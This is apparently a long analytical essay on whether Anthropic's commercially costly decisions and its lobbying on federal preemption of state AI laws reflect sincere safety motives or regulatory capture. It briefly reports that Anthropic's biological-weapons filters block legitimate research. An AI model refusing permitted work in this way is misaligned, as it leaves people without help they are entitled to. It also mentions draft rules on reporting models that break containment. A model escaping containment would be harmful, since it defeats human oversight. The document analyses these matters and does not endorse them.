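In October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he was answering Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over its leaked safety bill. Some of the decisions were political, such as supporting SB 53, and others concerned what Anthropic sells and to whom. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,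 accepted that the decisions had come at substantial cost, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the decision in ways the public could not see. If he is right, those cases are weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than Amodei's list implies.

Only two of the five choices in the table, the ban on Chinese-controlled companies and the restriction of Mythos, come from Amodei's list. Every estimate of a loss comes from Anthropic or its executives.

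| Choice | Estimated loss | Could Anthropic reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the first Claude from the public, 2022 | No figure | Yes, and it did in March 2023, after ChatGPT had taken the market |
| Refusing surveillance work for law-enforcement contractors, 2025 | No figure | Yes, by granting an exception |
| Refusing Chinese-controlled companies, from September 2025 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes, though customers may have settled with rivals |
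| Restricting Mythos, February to June 2026 | Much of a lead of several months | Yes, but it could not recover the lost time |
| Delaying pretraining, November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks | Yes, at any time |

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, the company said it had decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

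CSET read this as a signal of restraint. It argued in its case study that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by holding the model back and accepting the loss of future revenue, which CSET classed as an installment cost. It contrasted this with the rush to market that ChatGPT had set off. But CSET also thought that hardly anyone had noticed the signal, because Anthropic had explained the decision in the middle of a long document on its website. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was then on the board of OpenAI, which the report compared unfavorably with Anthropic. She had also worked for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that critics connect with Anthropic.

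The obscurity of this sacrifice makes it better evidence, because a company can't gain much of a reputation from something nobody hears about. The decision is also less connected to the later losses than they are to one another, since it came more than three years before Sacks's post and had nothing to do with Trump. And holding back a product is an odd first step for a company that hopes to dominate a market and then close it to others.

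However, the foreseeable cost of holding Claude back was much smaller than the cost in hindsight. Even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview", and few people in the spring of 2022 expected a chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. Anthropic was then a small research company with no commercial product, and it may not have been ready to sell Claude anyway. It also publicly gave its reasons after ChatGPT's success, when it had an obvious interest in explaining why it was late.

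### Surveillance requests and the exceptions

In September 2025 Reed Albergotti reported in Semafor that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law-enforcement agencies to use Claude for tasks that the company's usage policy forbids, including surveillance of American citizens. The policy limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude. In some top-secret settings Claude was the only leading model that the government had cleared, so contractors there could not switch to another.

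Neither side put a figure on the lost business. Anthropic also lost goodwill, a month before Sacks accused it of fear-mongering. It gained little publicity in return, since the story came from unnamed officials who were annoyed with the company. They suspected Anthropic of enforcing its policy selectively based on its politics, and complained that the vague wording allowed this. OpenAI's policy banned only "unauthorized" monitoring, so it could still allow lawful police work.

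The officials' suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic does make exceptions to its usage policy for governments. In June 2024 it announced that selected agencies could use Claude for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence, including work on human trafficking and covert influence campaigns. The policy allows Anthropic to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, which makes the restrictions a weaker commitment than rules it couldn't waive.

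Anthropic's answer is in the same policy. It grants an exception where the agency's legal powers and the safeguards keep the potential harm small, and it never agreed to one for domestic surveillance. That is a coherent principle, and the refusals of 2025 show that the company had applied it before the Pentagon dispute made it famous. (They reflect the same conviction as one of the red lines, so they shouldn't count as a second, independent piece of evidence.)

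Anthropic's other limits on government use have been less stable. In 2024 it said its restrictions on designing or using weapons would still apply to government customers. By early 2026 it had offered the Pentagon every use outside the two red lines. A critic can fairly say that most of the company's limits on government use were negotiable, and a defender can answer that it kept the two it cared about.

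### Customers owned in China

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies could buy it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In early September 2025 the company stopped this by refusing to serve any business that was more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it didn't offer Claude. Amodei said in October 2026 that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was still the only frontier company to have done this.

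The ban is the only one of the five choices with a dollar figure. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Amodei put it at "several hundred million dollars" in his public statement of 26 February 2026 on the Pentagon dispute. Nobody outside the company has checked either number, and Amodei cited his to show a hostile administration how patriotic Anthropic had been.

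If Anthropic gave up $300 million a year by refusing Chinese-owned customers, that would have been about 4% of its revenue at the October 2025 pace. The Pentagon agreement, at $200 million over two years, was worth about a third as much a year. On the company's own numbers, it gave up more by refusing those customers than it was risking that autumn by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic also stood to gain from the ban. It said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services, so dropping them reduced a security risk. The ban also makes it harder for Chinese AI developers to use Claude for distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. These developers sell some of the cheapest models that compete with Anthropic's, so a critic can describe the ban as a private way of raising rivals' costs. Amodei replied, in remarks Mowshowitz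 reprinted, that distillation is "not a major threat to us commercially" and that Anthropic fights it for reasons of national security.

The breadth of the ban supports him. It applies to Chinese-owned retailers and game studios as well as AI laboratories, and a company worried only about copying could have barred the laboratories and kept its other customers. But the ban is much weaker evidence against the charge of short-term capture, because politicians in both American parties favor being tough on China. It also spared Amodei from having to explain why Anthropic sold to Chinese-owned companies while he urged the government to stop chip makers from selling to China.

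### Holding back Mythos

By Amodei's account, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In between, a limited group of partners could use them for cyberdefence. Amodei said that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that the company had probably lost much of its lead of several months.

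Four months probably overstates the delay, since AI companies always spend some time testing a model before they sell it. But rivals did catch up. Alberto wrote in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic was preparing to release Mythos because OpenAI now had better models on public sale. That supports Amodei's claim about the lead but weakens the case for giving it up, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 normally and Alberto knew of no security incident that followed. Amodei argues that the delay gave many companies time to secure their systems before such models became common. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so defenders had only a short head start.

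Anthropic's gains are more contentious. Alberto argues that the White House had rejected pre-release review but adopted its voluntary scheme because Anthropic withheld Mythos. The scheme looked to him like a broader version of what Anthropic already did. Amodei had discussed Mythos with senior White House officials in April, while the model was still off the market. In May Anthropic also called Mythos a "wake-up call" in a policy paper, and used it to argue for tighter export controls, a law against distillation and faster government adoption of American AI.

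His best point is that Anthropic could have restricted the model without publicising it. By restricting it and publicly warning that it was dangerously good, Anthropic got credit for restraint and also advertised to investors that it had the most powerful model in the world.

But there are two problems with treating the restriction as a lobbying plan. First, Alberto himself relays the New York Times' report of two other reasons for the White House's change of mind: Sacks's departure as AI czar and growing public worry about AI in both parties. Second, when Anthropic first held the model back in February, the administration opposed reviews and was about to order every agency to stop using Claude. A company with a lobbying plan would have seen little chance that these officials would soon write the rules it wanted. By April, when Anthropic announced the model, a reaction from Washington was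 much easier to predict. The publicity is therefore better evidence of a political strategy than the restriction is.

Amodei has been open about the political aim. In the same list, he cited his June essay, which called for the government to have the power to block releases, as another choice that drew intense attacks. Official alarm about dangerous models also hurt Anthropic, through the June export controls.

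Amodei's list also includes Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which are so strict that they block legitimate research. He trained as a biologist, and he said that months of work had not fixed this. Biologists joke about the filters, and competitors sometimes cite them to sell their own models. Amodei gave no estimate of the lost sales. Any company would want to avoid blame for a biological attack, so self-interest explains part of the caution. But the filters irritate many more customers than they impress, and Anthropic loses sales for as long as it keeps them on, so they are hard to explain as publicity.

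### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or deployment of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. CSET calls this kind of signal "tying hands". Anthropic dropped the promise in the policy's third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

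Calvin put this change on his list of nine criticisms, along with a "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic had written to supplement the policy. He said the framework had no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei conceded some of Calvin's other points, including that Anthropic had mishandled the draft bill, but defended both the change and the framework. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's reason as the need for flexibility. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told Time magazine in February that stopping alone while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

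The defence is consistent with what Amodei has long said. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier pushes others to match its standards, and he thinks this works much less well if that company falls behind. Both a company that believed this and one that cared only about profit would regret promising to stop while others continued, so dropping the pledge is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

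Withdrawing the safety commitment does reduce the value of Anthropic's other promises. A public commitment is a costly signal only if breaking it hurts, and breaking this one seems to have hurt the company very little. Its revenue kept multiplying through the summer, and people admired its stand against the Pentagon the same week. Observers and Anthropic itself now know that it will withdraw a safety commitment that becomes expensive, so its next public commitment should count for less.

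The Pentagon had stated what refusing it would cost, and Anthropic could compare that cost with the rest of its business. The potential loss from keeping a promise to stop training had no such limit, because the company could have fallen behind the frontier. That week, Anthropic kept the commitment whose cost it could estimate and gave up the one that might have ruined it. A sincere company might do the same, but the choice suggests that there is a limit to what Anthropic will sacrifice.

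### The six-week delay

Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced a pause. Amodei wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and so had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The Associated Press, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

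Critics question whether the delay happened. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, where one reader suspected "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A post on X that Hot Air quotes claims that Anthropic missed its schedule and then called the slip moral restraint.

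Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is scornful of the announcement but offers better evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the newsletter's author believes that Anthropic did delay something. But nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough for pretraining to resume.

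The prospectus also bears on Anthropic's motive. In it, Anthropic disclosed the delay as a risk to investors, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It decided on the delay weeks before its shares began trading, when bad news could still have lowered the price. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei publicly presented the delay as an example for the industry. As with Mythos, the publicity looks more calculated than the decision.

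Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing, so any lost sales will come later, when the delayed model would have been ready. Anthropic may also have lost less ground to competitors than six weeks suggests. A LessWrong reader noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. But METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks a year earlier.

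The prospectus makes even a short delay look like a bigger sacrifice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down on its own beyond admitting embedded evaluators. By the end of November it had gone a little further, with the delay and the 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. By his count the company had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford these measures.

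Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, more than the 9% rise CNBC had reported. Tech Trenches cautions that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, so the essay may explain only part of the gain. Anthropic could hardly have counted on this quick gain when it chose the delay in October.

Anthropic could foresee a political benefit from the delay. Amodei wrote that he hoped the company's experience would help show lawmakers how pacing might work in practice, and the delay ends at about the time the new Congress takes its seats. But in late October Democrats had not yet won the House, so a company that slowed down only to get a law would have risked not getting one.

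January will be a better test than the announcement was. If the security work is unfinished then and a rival is about to release a stronger model, Anthropic will have to choose between delaying longer and keeping its competitive position. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could tell the public which it chose.

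## Opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

Anthropic lost goodwill in Washington by opposing federal preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. It did not turn away customers or lose contracts as a result. Defenders count this opposition as a costly choice because a large company would usually prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules. In October 2026, however, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would have overridden parts of state laws that Anthropic had publicly supported.

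### What preemption would do

Congress can preempt state law in several ways. A moratorium bars states from regulating but sets no federal rule. A federal ceiling replaces state rules on a subject, including stricter ones, with a national rule. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, so states can set stricter ones.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint for a federal framework and warns that Congress could preempt state laws immediately, while the testing methods and certified assessors meant to replace them would take years to build. Until then, states would have neither their own laws nor a working federal replacement.

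### What capture theory predicts

The simplest prediction is that a large AI company will want preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for a single federal standard, and quotes a Cato Institute analyst on the fear that a patchwork of state laws would disrupt innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, although Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. A company seeking favours from current officials would support preemption, or at least keep quiet while others lobbied for it.

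But much state AI legislation deals with matters such as deepfakes, privacy and workplace surveillance. Only a few states, including California, New York and Illinois, have passed safety laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, which are the rules that concern Anthropic most. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Complying with a few laws that require roughly what it already does costs Anthropic little, so it gave up less by defending them than it would have if every state had its own rules for these developers.

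Capture theory also suggests that an incumbent might want to keep state laws, and one reason is that they can weigh more on smaller rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten states each pass a law that costs any covered developer $5 million a year. The combined $50 million is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $65 billion, but 10% for one earning $500 million. Replacing those laws with a single federal rule costing $5 million would save each company $45 million, a far larger share of revenue for the smaller one. This motive is weak where state laws exempt companies below $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 does, because the laws then weigh heavily only on rivals just above that threshold.

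The other reason is leverage. If state laws multiply, the rest of the industry becomes more willing to accept a federal law, and a company that helped shape the state laws has an advantage in shaping the federal one. In June 2026, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* quoted a person familiar with the industry's thinking who complained that states were "getting out ahead of the federal preemption" and said companies were growing impatient.

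A sincere company would oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, and so would a company using the states as leverage. They would behave differently only later, when Congress offered a federal law in exchange for the state ones. The sincere company would hold out for a federal law at least as strong as the laws it replaced, while the other would accept weaker rules if they suited it.

### The fight over the moratorium

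In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that by the end of May Anthropic was privately lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. At a meeting, White House officials complained about the lobbying and about Anthropic's hiring of former Biden administration staff, though the company also employed people who had worked for Republicans. Most technology executives were trying to influence the administration from within at the time.

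Anthropic declined to comment on the story, so it gained no public credit for lobbying that was already straining its relations. On 5 June, Amodei made the argument publicly in a guest essay in *The New York Times*. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he urged lawmakers to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state regulation for a decade. He also accepted that a federal standard, once in place, could override state rules, so his objection was to preemption without such a standard.

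On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, which makes Anthropic's stand look safer in hindsight than it was in May. The company had risked angering the officials who then controlled federal AI policy, and it could not have known that nearly every senator would take its side. Taking that risk is good evidence against short-term capture. It is little evidence against the possibility that Anthropic wanted to use state laws as leverage, since a company that hoped to trade them for a federal law would first have to save them.

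### The administration tries again

Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* reports that House Republicans considered adding the moratorium to the annual defence bill in late 2025 but backed down. On 11 December, Trump instead signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Governors of both parties objected. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said an executive order could not block states.

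In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither was a statute, so preemption still depended on Congress.

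Throughout this period, Anthropic kept the position it took when it endorsed SB 53, that it preferred federal rules but would not wait for Washington. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quotes this position.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have imposed audits and safety duties on the largest developers and, for three years, preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, among the critics of its preemption clause. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the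 Institute for Law & AI, describes the draft as the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but argues that its sweeping preemption made it worse than no bill.

Six days after the House draft appeared, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should preempt state law only through a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it wrote, preemption should cover only specific functions such as catastrophic-risk testing, courts should resolve ambiguity in the states' favour, and compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits.

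These terms were more demanding than those Amodei had named a year earlier, when he was asking mainly for transparency. They also let outsiders check the company's later conduct by comparing bills with the framework.

In July, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (*US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*). Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The disclosure requirement would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, but denying the department that power would protect Anthropic, whose newest models the department had just forced offline. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold,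 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### The leaked draft

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly pitching its own bill on Capitol Hill. The bill would require developers to test frontier models, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and review each company periodically. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a company could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

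In return, the bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. These are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. One critic of the draft estimated that it would replace almost all of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The table compares the draft with Anthropic's June framework and the FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Details of the FRONTIER Act come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Broadband Breakfast and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

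| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government may halt a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, or missing or inadequate evaluation (one suggested approach) | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, and the risk must be foreseeable and imminent |
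| Dangers that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, some crimes a model commits unsupervised, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Who orders the halt | An agency, possibly only through a court | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
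| Evaluators | Independent, with licensing, ratings and random assignment as options | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| State laws displaced | None, unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Existing and new duties on the same subjects |

Public criticism concentrated on the threshold. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The FRONTIER Act has the same figures, though, and Anthropic took them from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft uses them to set the point at which the government may stop a model. A threshold that is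 reasonable for planning and disclosure can be far too high for that purpose. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents the leading labs had recently disclosed caused damage on that scale.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI found a more serious problem in the way two provisions combined. The draft appeared to stop states from suspending a model to protect their citizens from imminent catastrophe, leaving that power to the federal government alone. To suspend a model, the federal agency head would have to show in detail that no alternative would work. The court would have to weigh the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, but would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin concluded that the bill would protect the public less than existing law does.

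Calvin's comments appear in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz had not yet read the full text and relied on people who had, including some who liked the bill better than he did. He found that the draft had stronger preemption, stronger transparency and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. He inferred that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

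The timing also bothered him because Republicans still controlled Congress. He had warned that someone would use the weeks after the election to trade away state laws for some transparency and little enforcement, but he had not expected it to be Anthropic.

Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic for proposing a bill at all. He liked its provisions for continuing auditors with better access to information, but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write detailed rules. He also noted that the government would not license the auditors, and wrote that without licences they would compete to offer the labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had described this danger itself in June, when it suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random.

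Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, made the criticism that bears most directly on Anthropic's consistency. He argued that the draft was weaker than the June framework, and in places weaker than state law, so by the standard Anthropic set in that framework it should not have preempted anything.

### Cimino's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on X a few days later, and Mowshowitz reprinted the reply with his own comments. Cimino said the company had held since 2024 that Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". He said any preemption should be "scalpel-like" and the resulting national policy should be stronger and broader than what the states could achieve separately. He pointed out that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserved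 their common law on liability.

Anthropic's record has supported Cimino on the principle since at least Amodei's June 2025 essay. The dispute is about whether the draft met the condition, and Cimino did not really claim that it did. He said the company would revise the preemption language to match its framework better and to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not constrain regulation.

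He said the company wanted courts to act quickly on halting a model in an emergency, much as they do over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but also wanted a safeguard against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison undercut the draft, because under American workplace safety law an official can obtain a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. He argued that a regulator should likewise be able to take down a dangerous model and argue about it afterwards.

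Cimino defended the thresholds as the ones California uses but said it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He listed two changes made after the summer's incidents: a court could halt a model's use inside the company as well as its release, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. Mowshowitz agreed that the power to halt internal use was a big improvement. He still thought a draft circulated in September should have asked for more than a compromise from the summer, because anyone who circulates a bill is showing Congress what they want.

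Cimino's account of bargaining explains why Anthropic accepted some preemption, but not why its opening offer asked for less than it had in its published June position. Negotiators who expect to be pushed down usually start by asking for more than they want.

### Where rivals stand

Anthropic's opposition to federal preemption in 2025 set it apart from its rivals. In March, Google supported federal preemption of state laws on frontier models in its comments on the White House's AI Action Plan. OpenAI asked in its own submission for relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz became a founding funder of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that campaigns for one national framework in place of state laws.

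Elon Musk's xAI took the most direct route, suing Colorado on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI Act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and in May the state replaced the law with a narrower one.

Meta budgeted $65 million for the midterm elections, which Mowshowitz describes as anti-regulation money, and then withdrew $25 million. Anthropic had given $20 million to a committee on the other side. Meta's spending is better evidence of its general attitude to regulation than of which kind of preemption it would accept.

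OpenAI's position changed during 2026. By June it favoured what Semafor calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress builds on existing state measures, including a relatively strong Illinois law that Anthropic also supported. Altman was promoting a federal blueprint with mandatory review of models. The two companies now broadly agreed that a federal law should be based on state law, so opposing a bare moratorium set Anthropic apart less sharply than it had a year before.

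Anthropic and OpenAI still differed on state legislation. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a frontier safety bill that it said "raises the bar", while OpenAI objected to the AI language and asked for something closer to the Illinois law (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). Anthropic's support could be sincere, but it also fits the leverage theory, in which each new state law makes the industry more eager for a federal deal.

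### Who would carry the burden

The draft's costs would fall on a handful of companies. In the June framework, the duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies covered. If the draft kept both the computing and the financial test, as Baker Botts' description implies, the low computing threshold that Hot Air criticised would catch few additional developers, so it would not be good evidence that Anthropic wanted to spread the burden to small firms.

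The FRONTIER Act isn't consistently easier on smaller developers than Anthropic's framework. Its main transparency duties apply to a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A lab with no sales that spends $1.2 billion a year on research would fall under Anthropic's framework but not be subject to those duties. A lab that trains above 10^26 operations, earns $100 million a year and spends $400 million a year would be subject to those duties but fall outside Anthropic's framework.

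Among the covered companies, the law would burden Anthropic less than rivals that do less safety work. Anthropic already publishes safety frameworks and risk reports and admits outside reviewers, so the law would mostly require what it does now, while those rivals would have to catch up. Anthropic gave a version of this as a reason for supporting SB 53, warning that without such a law, competition could push labs to cut their safety work and publish less about it. A safety advocate would call this preventing a race to the bottom, and an economist could just as accurately call it raising rivals' costs. These rivals are some of the richest companies in the world, so this concern is very different from Sacks's complaint about startups.

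Federal preemption would mainly help Anthropic and its largest competitors, freeing them from several overlapping state regimes and from the risk that a state might pass a much stricter law. It would save startups almost nothing, because the main duties in the state frontier laws don't apply to most small developers.

Developers of open-weight models would have a harder time with the framework. It would require covered developers to protect their model weights from theft and test those defences regularly, which makes sense only for a company that keeps its weights secret. One of its suggested remedies is to restrict access to models already in use, and no court can do that to copies that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator worried about an open model would have to act before its release, when proving an imminent catastrophe is hardest, so the draft's high bar for halting a model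 could protect open developers as well as Anthropic. (The FRONTIER Act deals with the problem earlier, by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment.)

The framework's provision on distillation is the one that most plainly serves Anthropic's own interests. It would set up channels for developers to tell the government and one another about attempts to copy their models. Anthropic and other sellers of closed models would benefit most.

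### Does the leak weaken the signal?

The leak doesn't affect the case against short-term capture. Anthropic angered the White House in 2025 by defending state laws when staying silent would have done it no harm, and a bill circulated sixteen months later doesn't change the risk the company took then.

Anthropic's proposal for a federal law weakens the argument that it is not seeking long-term regulatory capture. The leverage theory predicted that Anthropic would defend state laws until it could trade them for a federal law on terms that suited it. In the autumn of 2026, the company privately showed a few offices a draft that proposed roughly this trade. The draft is better evidence than most, and shows more about Anthropic's priorities than an essay by Amodei would, because the company had no public audience to impress.

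How much the case weakens depends on the best innocent explanation, that Anthropic feared the executive branch. The journalist Kelsey Piper thought Anthropic was terrified of giving the government a flexible power to stop it at short notice, and Bullock agreed that the emergency powers would be the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. Anthropic had good reason to worry, because Hegseth had blacklisted it in February and the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to force its models offline.

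Suppose that before the leak an observer thinks Anthropic is twice as likely to be sincere as to be seeking long-term capture. If a sincere company would have circulated this draft 15% of the time and a company seeking long-term capture 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 15/40, and the probability of sincerity falls from 67% to 43%. If the observer thinks a sincere company would have circulated it 30% of the time because it feared the executive, the probability falls only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show that Bullock and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about how likely a sincere company was to circulate the draft.

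Fear of the executive explains the draft's inclusion of a judge, its heavy burden of proof and its ban on action by other agencies, but it does much less to explain the preemption clauses. A company that distrusted Washington and believed its models might be catastrophic would want California and New York to keep whatever power they had to intervene. The draft would have weakened both the state and federal safeguards. Fear also explains the draft less well than it first appears to, since Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls, the tool used to shut down Anthropic's models.

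A sincere company could still have written those clauses to win Republican votes. If so, Anthropic misjudged what it could get. On 3 November voters gave Democrats control of both houses, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a floor, so that stronger state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

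Eleven days after Trahan's outline, Amodei also wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards for states to build on. By the standard of the June framework, this position is better than the October draft, and it gives up the protection from stricter state laws that a company seeking regulatory capture would value most. But Anthropic adopted it after its allies had attacked the draft and the incoming majority had made a federal ceiling on state rules unlikely to pass, so the company sacrificed very little.

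## The dispute with Nvidia over chip exports to China

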